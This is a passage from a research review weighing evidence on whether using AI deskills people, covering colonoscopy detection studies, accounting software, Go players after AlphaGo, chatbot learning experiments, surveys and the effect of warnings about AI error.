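The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret, because about 17 months passed on average between their first and last phases. They might have improved over that time without AI, in which case an unchanged score could mean that the AI slowed their learning. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, but they had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and reported that those who trained with it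 later did better on their own. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced that result.

### Why the results differ

| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Japan (Okumura and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | One centre, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Did they still use AI for other patients? | Yes | Yes | No |
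| Length of study | About 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | Did not decline | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the second row. The Polish study measured how doctors work without AI while they still use it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured how they work after they have stopped using it. A doctor who switches back and forth may keep expecting the AI's help, but stop expecting it within weeks of the AI's removal. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Their data could help test this, because a brief dip in performance should appear in each doctor's first few colonoscopies after the AI was removed, even if it doesn't show in the average for the whole phase.

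However, the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. If regular AI use were enough to make doctors worse without it, Okumura and colleagues should have seen a decline too. Detection might have dipped early and recovered as doctors got used to working both ways, in which case a three-month study would catch the dip at its worst. Alternatively, the Polish decline may have had another cause.

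Doctors may also have relied on the AI to different degrees. It came on automatically in Poland, but endoscopists in Norway had to switch it on themselves, and the experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it. People who pay little attention to an aid should be little affected when it is removed. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using such AI because frequent false alarms distracted them, while those early in their careers often responded to every alert. If experienced Norwegians felt the same way as the late-career Canadians, the Norwegian study may reveal little about experienced doctors who do rely on AI. But the Polish doctors were also late in their careers on average, so age and experience can't be the whole explanation.

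The choice of measure may also matter. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, so the fall was probably among less advanced adenomas, many of which are small. The Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 millimetres, so Pedersen and colleagues would not have seen a decline in doctors' ability to spot the smallest polyps. Such a decline would also matter less to patients, since the smallest polyps are the least likely to become cancer.

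The Polish study found a fall and the Norwegian study found no change, but their confidence intervals overlap. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and the Norwegian interval was 0.76 to 1.12. By a rough calculation, two studies of the same true effect would differ by at least this much about 7 per cent of the time. The data would fit a modest fall in both countries, but they would also fit no effect in Norway and a change in patients in Poland.

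None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so each doctor's results may reflect other changes over the same months. Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss is still possible. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez also treats the Polish result as an early signal, not as proof of lasting harm, and describes it as the only direct evidence the search found, although the other two studies had already appeared.

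### The trial in US veterans' hospitals

A much larger trial may not settle the matter. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly assigned to receive AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 without it.

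But this trial tested the effect of making AI available and did not record whether the doctor used it in a given procedure, so nobody can check whether detection fell in the unaided colonoscopies at the AI sites. According to the GI & Hepatology News article *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of the doctors who answered a survey used the AI in more than 80 per cent of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. If doctors used it in exactly 80 per cent of all procedures and their detection rate fell by six percentage points in the rest, a site's overall rate would fall by only 1.2 points, which the benefit of the AI could easily conceal. Dominitz and colleagues describe the question of deskilling as undetermined.

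Budzyń and colleagues suggested that AI may look better in randomised trials than it is, because the doctors in the comparison group have also used AI and have become worse without it. That can't explain the gain in the trial at the veterans' hospitals, where detection improved by almost five points relative to sites that had not received the AI.

Deskilling will be difficult to study at the same hospitals. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the veterans' health service has decided to buy the AI for all its facilities, so there will soon be no sites without it. The service could still switch the AI off for a few weeks at randomly chosen sites and measure how detection changes.

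### When software does the whole task

Accountants who use software may not have to do any of the work it automates, whereas an endoscopist using AI still has to look at the bowel. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose software managed records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and calculated how they lost value over time. When the firm stopped using the software after years of relying on it, it found that staff could no longer do the task properly.

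Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how accountants' reliance on software and their inattention to it reinforced each other. As the software proved dependable, the accountants paid less attention to what it was doing, checked its results less and made less effort to keep up their knowledge. Knowing less then made them rely on it more. They were still responsible for the accounts, but neither they nor their managers fully recognised how much knowledge the accountants had lost.

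This is the kind of loss that Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated plants, and it fits the idea of lost practice much better than the Polish results do. The accountants relied on the software for years and had no days without it to practise. But this is a case study of one firm, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had no test scores from before the software arrived. They relied on people's accounts of how the work had changed, so it is hard to tell staff who forgot the task from newer staff who never learned it.

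In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed a "theory of technology dominance", which predicts that professionals who rely on an intelligent aid for long enough will lose expertise. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) tested this in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* by comparing auditors whose firms used different software. Auditors who were used to software that prescribed more of their work showed less knowledge of business risks when they had to work without it.

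That fits the theory, but the auditors weren't randomly assigned to firms. A firm that chooses rigid software may also hire less knowledgeable people or train them less. As with the pilots who flew by hand less often, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the technology.

### Why Go players got better

In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and strong Go programs soon became available to everyone. If exposure to superior AI were enough to make experts lose skill, professional Go players should have been among the first to get worse.

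In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred. They judged a move to be better the less it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. For example, if the player's move gave a 47 per cent chance and the program's gave 50, the player had lost three percentage points.

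The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also began to make more moves that no one had tried in the same position before, and these moves were better than earlier novel moves. So the players did more than memorise sequences from the AI's games.

The players studied with AI between games and competed without it, because tournaments forbid its use. A professional can choose a move, see how the program rates it, try alternatives and find out why one fails. Each official game tests the player's unaided skill, with money and reputation at stake. The accountants, by contrast, received finished results and had no reason to try the task themselves.

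An endoscopist is somewhere between the two. The AI's box can appear before the doctor has noticed anything, so the doctor has no chance to find the polyp unaided. But a doctor who realises they would have missed the polyp may learn from seeing where it is. Another kind of AI judges what type of polyp the doctor has found, and a laboratory can later check whether the doctor and the AI were right. This is closer to how Go players learn. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that doctors' performance on this task improved over time.

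The Go results have some limitations. Shin and colleagues compared play before and after AI without a group of professionals who never used it. The players' habits most likely explain their improvement, but no one has tested this by assigning some professionals to study with AI and others to receive its moves during play. The results also depend on a program to judge the moves. If players had copied a mistake that such programs share, the program would probably have scored it as an improvement. Strong Go programs misjudge certain unusual positions badly, although these rarely come up in ordinary games. The players almost certainly got better overall, but this method can't show whether they also adopted some of the AI's errors.

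### Lost skill and acquired bias

In *Ontological deskilling*, a philosophical paper on medical expertise, Germenis (2026) describes two common accounts of how AI might deskill doctors. In the first, doctors lose skills because they stop using them, and in the second, AI distorts their judgement, for instance by persuading them to abandon a correct diagnosis. Calling both "deskilling" makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other, even though losing a skill leads to many kinds of mistakes while acquiring a bias leads mainly to one kind.

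Colonoscopy could show whether doctors have come to depend on AI or have learned from it what is worth looking at, because AI mostly helps them find small adenomas. In the veterans' hospitals, it did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and pale and can also become cancer. Without the AI, doctors who had come to depend on it would miss more small adenomas, while doctors who had learned from it would miss more serrated lesions, because it had seldom drawn their attention to them.

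In Poland, the fall in detection seems to have been among less advanced adenomas, the kind AI is good at finding. This suggests, if anything, that doctors came to depend on the AI rather than adopting its weaknesses. But Budzyń and colleagues left serrated lesions out of their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues counted them together with other polyps, so neither study could have shown that doctors had adopted the AI's weakness at finding them.

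Lost skill is also easier to notice than a mistaken rule learned from an AI. The accountants got stuck soon after the software was gone, which made their lost skill obvious. People who had picked up the AI's rule in the tissue-sample experiments kept classifying samples without the AI, and most of their answers were right. A firm or hospital that switches off its AI for a day may therefore discover whether its staff can still do a task, but not notice that they have learned to do part of it wrongly.

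## Do people reason worse or give up sooner after using a chatbot?

Often they do, at least for the first few minutes afterward. In most experiments where people used a chatbot and then lost access to it, they did worse at the same kind of task than people who had worked without one, and in some they also gave up more often. But in two of the larger experiments they did as well or slightly better. None of these experiments tested whether using a chatbot makes people worse at reasoning in general.

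Unlike the endoscopists and accountants, who already had skills they could lose, many people in the chatbot experiments were learning something new. A poor score without the chatbot may only mean that they never learned it.

### Fractions and reading

Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In Experiment 1, people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

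On those last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

That gap is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the same share of the AI group would have failed these checks without the AI, about 44 such people stayed in. In the extreme case where those 44 solved none of the test problems, the rest of the AI group must have solved 75 per cent, which would leave no gap.

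Experiment 2 fixed this by giving all 667 participants three easy problems before anyone had the AI, and using the results to decide whom to exclude. The exclusions removed about 12 per cent of each group. The researchers also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, then removed both the sidebar and the AI, so that both groups saw the screen change. The gap shrank, with former AI users solving 71 per cent of the problems and the comparison group 77 per cent, or about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. Former AI users skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the comparison group 7 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

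Experiment 3 used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. One group answered five questions with the AI and the other answered five without it, then everyone answered three more alone. On those last three, the group that had used the AI solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the other group solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of these gaps come from people giving up. Dividing the share of problems solved by the share attempted shows how people did when they tried:

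| Experiment | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI | Right when they tried, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| 2 (fractions) | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3 (reading) | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

Former AI users made more mistakes even on the problems they attempted, so giving up sooner isn't the whole explanation. Lack of practice probably matters too. In the fraction experiments, the comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems and seen the solution whenever they went wrong, while many in the AI group had mostly copied answers.

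Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have given up because their expectations of effort had changed, or because they had not struggled with the earlier problems and so never found out that they could solve them. Some people may also have skipped problems out of annoyance, which would soon pass. The AI group had lost something useful in the middle of a task, whereas the comparison group in Experiment 2 had lost only solutions to problems it had finished. While the AI group still had the AI, it skipped less than the comparison group, much as people rarely say "I don't know" when an AI offers them an answer.

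### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved without it | Skipped without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. In the third row, people who had the AI and ignored it solved 12 percentage points more than the comparison group. They didn't use the AI, so they were probably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with. The gap between people who asked for answers and the comparison group is also 12 points, so similar differences between people could explain it.

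Liu and colleagues point out that all four groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But the pretest had three easy problems, which isn't enough to tell who finds long fraction problems tedious and who enjoys them.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because the students did not choose which kind of help they got. According to PsyPost, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group with neither.

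The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports that students with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than the third group on the practice problems, and students with the tutor did 127 per cent better. On an exam taken without help, the plain-chatbot group did 17 per cent worse than the third group, while the tutor group did about as well as the third group. These percentages are relative, so if the third group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

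The tutor therefore prevented the harm but did not improve learning. Its users did more than twice as well in practice as students working alone, but no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated how much both AI groups had learned.

### Programmers and a surprise test

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant, and the AI group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others (InfoQ, 2026).

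The paper reports this as a 17 per cent reduction, the same figure as in the Turkish experiment, but the drop here is 17 percentage points. In relative terms, the programmers with AI scored about a quarter lower.

The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they got more practice at fixing them. People who use AI may therefore miss out on the experience they need to check the code it writes, which is a problem for companies that want them to do so.

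Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the average for the group without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and, as in Liu's study, self-selected.

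Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a short talk on a topic in AI, and randomly chose half of them to use ChatGPT. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 per cent right, and the others got 68.5 per cent.

This is good evidence that the effect of AI on learning can still be visible after six weeks, but weaker evidence about why. Students with ChatGPT spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work, while the others spent 5.8. After Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 1.10 to 0.65 points out of 10. He reports a confidence interval of 0.19 to 1.11 for the adjusted gap, but the standard errors he gives for the two groups imply an interval from about 0 to 1.3. The students with ChatGPT may have remembered less mainly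 because they studied less.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. But he didn't test anyone just after the talks, and he assumed in his forgetting curves that both groups started at 100 per cent. The groups may have learned different amounts and then forgotten at the same rate.

Only 85 of the 120 students in Barcaui's study took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35 and 25 per cent of the no-AI group used AI anyway. If Barcaui's comparison group did the same, the true effect of ChatGPT could be larger than he found.

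### Experiments that found no harm

Some students learn more with a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Only some were allowed to use ChatGPT, and supervisors enforced this. On a test taken afterwards without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

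Both groups studied for about the same time. Students with ChatGPT spent slightly less of it writing and slightly more reading and searching, and most often asked the chatbot to explain things. Study time was very different in Barcaui's experiment, where students with ChatGPT stopped early. If students use a chatbot to study for fewer hours, they could learn less over a term even if they learn more per hour.

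The few students who mainly had ChatGPT write the essay did worse a week later than those who used it to help them understand. Again, the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have already differed.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina read several documents about a business problem and wrote to an imaginary boss with a diagnosis and a solution. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. Right afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI, and those who had used AI did no worse than the others. Among people with less education, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

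But these questions were about the case they had just worked on. If the AI had told someone that late deliveries were the root of the problem, for example, they only had to remember it. They might have been no better at diagnosing a new case, or even worse. Cruces and colleagues say the follow-up is not a general test of skill.

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues falls between these results. Once the AI was gone, the randomly assigned groups were equally accurate, but people who had been able to get cheap help were slower. People who had asked for help went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. This comparison is not randomised, because 33 of the 75 people who never asked could have. In the study's statistical model, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, but the number of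 requests did not predict improvement. This supports the idea that people learn by trying first, although people who try longer may also be more interested in puzzles.

| Experiment | People analysed | Task | Delay before unaided test | Result after AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1 | 305 adults | Fractions | None | 57% v 74% solved |
| Liu and colleagues, 2 | 585 adults | Fractions | None | 71% v 77% solved |
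| Liu and colleagues, 3 | 168 adults | Reading | None | 76% v 89% solved |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school students | Mathematics | Same session | 17% lower with plain chatbot, about equal with tutor |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | New code library | None | 50% v 67% |
| Barcaui | 85 students | Topics in AI | About 45 days | 57.5% v 68.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults | Logic puzzles | Short break | Equal accuracy, slower after cheap help |
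| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Technical topic | None, then one week | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | Business problem | None | No worse |

These experiments differed in whether people had a reason to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic and their pay depended on their performance. Cruces and colleagues paid people partly for their answers after the AI was gone, and Wu and colleagues paid for each puzzle solved. The harm was weak or absent in these three experiments. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could, Liu and colleagues paid nothing extra for right answers, and Barcaui's students didn't know that a test was coming. If people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit, as they seemed to do in the maze experiments, those with nothing to gain from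 learning should be the most likely to let the AI do the work.

The experiments differ in too many other ways for this pattern to prove much. What the tests measured also matters, because reading a chatbot's explanation can teach a student facts about gene editing more easily than it can teach them to debug code.

### Not learning, losing ability and giving up

People who have used a chatbot can do badly without it because they didn't learn the task, have lost an ability they once had, or have stopped trying. Most of the harm in these experiments came from not learning the task. The programmers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose, and the Turkish students were practising for an exam on what they had just been taught.

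The adults in Liu's experiments learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with GPT-5 is unlikely to have removed that knowledge. In Experiment 2, people who used the AI mainly for answers had a solve rate 11 points lower than on the pretest and a skip rate 11 points higher, so giving up could account for the whole fall. The pretest also contained only the easiest kind of problem.

The best evidence of lost motivation is the extra skipping in Experiments 1 and 3, but it is unclear whether people were less willing to think or only less willing to solve fraction problems for a researcher without pay. Liu and colleagues could test this by paying some participants for each correct answer after the AI is removed.

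None of this shows that people's reasoning in general got worse. Liu and colleagues take the reading results as a sign that AI assistance reduces persistence in general and not just in arithmetic, but they tested each person only on the skill that person had practised, either fractions or reading. To show a general change, they would have to find that people who had AI help with fractions gave up sooner on reading. The AI in the fraction experiments also had the correct solutions, so the results can't show whether people would have adopted its errors.

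### Brain activity and "cognitive debt"

No randomised experiments of similar quality have measured effects that build up over months. The most famous attempt to measure such effects is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used EEG, which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, to record people's brain activity while those people wrote essays.

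*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays in three sessions over four months, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. In a fourth session, 18 people came back, and those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, while those who had used neither tool wrote with ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when ChatGPT users wrote without it, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

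The results from the first three sessions come from people who were using ChatGPT at the time. We would expect their brain activity to differ from that of people writing alone, because ChatGPT was writing part of their essays. Only the fourth session can show an after-effect, but it had 18 people in two groups, and they wrote on topics they had seen before. To separate the effect of past ChatGPT use from familiarity with the topic, the study would have needed a group that wrote about a familiar topic with its usual tool.

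Stanković and colleagues have several statistical objections to the study by Kosmyna and colleagues. They calculate that it needed about 159 people. It also involved up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, of which about 50 would look significant by chance without a correction. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but they don't explain the correction well enough for others to check it. Their paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

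Even a reliable difference in brain connections would be hard to interpret because, as Stanković and colleagues note, it could reflect a change of strategy, attention or motivation. They also point out that the search-engine group could quote from their own essays just as well as people who used no tool, which doesn't fit the idea that more help from a tool means more debt.

The finding of poor quoting is more believable because a similar result appears elsewhere. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of students who had coded without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program straight afterwards, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. After 48 hours, the figures were 65 and 45 per cent. But people naturally remember their own words better than a machine's, so forgetting a line of code doesn't mean that someone has become worse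 at programming.

### What surveys can and can't show

Unlike the experiments, surveys cover people who have used AI in their own lives for months or years. Articles on AI and critical thinking repeatedly cite three of these surveys.

Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in office and professional jobs, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, particularly if they were confident in it. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it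 routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand things and less critical thinking.

Such results could appear even if AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 students enjoy hard thinking and score 70 on a test of critical thinking, while the other 500 dislike it and score 50. AI changes nobody's score, but 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second use it heavily. The 400 heavy users will then average 55 and the 600 others about 63. A researcher who sees only AI use and test scores may conclude that heavy use lowered the scores.

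More elaborate statistics don't solve this. Choudhuri and colleagues ask how AI use "affects" students' habits, and fit a model in which trust leads to routine use and routine use leads to less engagement. The model can estimate how strong each link is if those causal directions are correct, but it can't show that they are. The same is true of Gerlich's result, since data that fit a chain from AI use through offloading to weak thinking could also fit a chain in the opposite direction.

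Random assignment deals with this problem by giving each group about the same mix of people. Researchers could also follow the same students for years to see whether their thinking changes after they start using AI. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with teaching software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could answer, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things about students may have changed over those years, but the analysis at least measures what they did and knew, and it fits Barcaui's finding that people with a chatbot study less.

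What people say about their own thinking is less reliable. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) relied on such reports and warns that they may not capture how deeply people think. Someone who has read that ChatGPT makes people lazy may describe themselves as lazy. People who think carefully may also judge their own thinking more harshly than people who don't.

People may report less effort when they are using a good tool properly. According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that critical thinking shifted from producing work to checking information, combining answers and overseeing the task, which may take less effort. Lee and colleagues surveyed people about work they did with AI, so the results provide little evidence of how well those people think without it.

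### Does dependence continue after people stop?

A person who depends on a chatbot may do badly without it or be unable to stop using it. The experiments above mostly measured the first kind of dependence, over a few minutes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about the second.

The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the main study, 81 per cent kept to the rules, helped by an $80 bonus. The two-week group did not report working significantly longer hours than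 the one-day group, so losing the AI doesn't seem to have left them struggling to finish their work, though the researchers didn't measure its quality.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group. But the usage records, which only about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference between the groups in messages or time spent. The two-week group may have changed how they thought about their AI use more than the use itself, or the study could have missed a real reduction because of the missing records. Either way, the mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much they use AI.

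The study's main results concern loneliness. People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and met more people, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT.

At the follow-up, they also reported feeling more competent. This doesn't show that their reasoning had recovered, because Zhao and colleagues asked people how capable they felt and did not test what they could do. The feeling also wasn't significantly stronger at the end of the two weeks without AI, and appeared only after people were free to use it again. People may well feel proud of managing without ChatGPT for two weeks, whether or not they reason any better.

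The experiment therefore does not show whether regular users reason worse than they otherwise would, or whether a break would help. It does suggest that many can stop using AI for two weeks if someone pays them. But it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who depend on it most may have refused.

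## Can warnings, training or rules prevent the effect?

These measures can partly prevent the effect. Warning people before they use an AI probably makes them less likely to repeat its errors after they stop using it, at least for the next few minutes. But while they are using the AI, people who have read a warning may still follow its wrong advice almost as often as people who haven't. Other measures, such as making people answer before they see the advice, have reduced errors while people are using the aid, but researchers have rarely checked what happens after they stop.

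### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran the tissue-sample task three more times. People classified 60 samples with an AI's labels and then 25 without them, and the AI always mislabelled one type of sample. The researchers varied the information people read before they started.

In Experiment 1, one group of students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third group read neither. (The true figures were about 17 and 83 per cent.) In Experiment 2, half the participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 repeated this and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

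| Experiment | What people read | People | Errors with the AI | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

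Experiment 1 is weaker evidence of an after-effect than it appears from these averages. The groups differed significantly only on the last five of the ten mislabelled samples, while the AI was still on. By then the uninformed students were following the AI more than they had at first, while those who had read "20% wrong" were as cautious as before. Once the AI was off, the uninformed students' errors fell sharply and the groups no longer differed significantly. So the warning kept reliance on the AI from growing, but Experiment 1 alone doesn't show that it prevented bias inheritance.

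Vicente and Matute also recommend emphasising the error rate, but their results don't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Only the "20% wrong" message produced a significant improvement over no information, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute cite earlier research by Kim and Song, who found no difference between the two ways of presenting an AI's accuracy.

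The uninformed students gave the most accurate estimate afterwards of how often the AI had been wrong. They guessed 22 per cent, compared with 27 and 35 per cent in the other groups, yet they made the most errors. Knowing roughly how often an AI fails doesn't help much if you can't tell which answers are wrong. None of these warnings told people which type of sample to watch for.

Experiment 2 provides the best evidence that a warning reduces bias inheritance. People who read the warning made about half as many errors as those who didn't, both while using the AI and afterwards. Based on the averages and spreads reported in the paper, the difference once the AI was removed was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 23.

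In Experiment 3, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who had read it still misclassified 32 per cent of the mislabelled samples, eight times the rate among people working alone. Once the AI was off, their error rate was 15 per cent, halfway between the 6 per cent of people who had never had the AI and the 24 per cent of unwarned AI users. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced bias inheritance, because the warned group was no longer significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned group was not significantly better than the unwarned group either, so the same reasoning would also support the conclusion that the warning did nothing.

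The three experiments are more informative when combined. In each, people who had read about the AI's errors made fewer of those errors after they stopped using it than people who had not, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the combined difference is about 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 17. The warnings therefore probably reduced bias inheritance but did not eliminate it.

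The warnings may not have stopped the error from spreading to new cases. On samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had read a warning gave the biased answer slightly less often than those who had not (45 against 54 per cent in Experiment 1, and 59 against 66 per cent in Experiment 2), but neither difference was statistically significant.

People classified the other samples about equally well with or without the warnings, so the warnings did no apparent harm. But the task was so easy that people could reject a bad label without the AI's help. In harder work, a warning could lead people to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model. They also describe a study by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong recommendations despite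 knowing its limitations.

The timing of a warning may also matter. The participants read the warning once, a few minutes before they needed it, whereas someone who sees the same notice every morning may stop reading it. A warning may also be less useful to people who have already adopted an error. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the AI's bias after they had finished writing did not undo the change in their opinions.

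### Seeing the aid fail, and answering for the result

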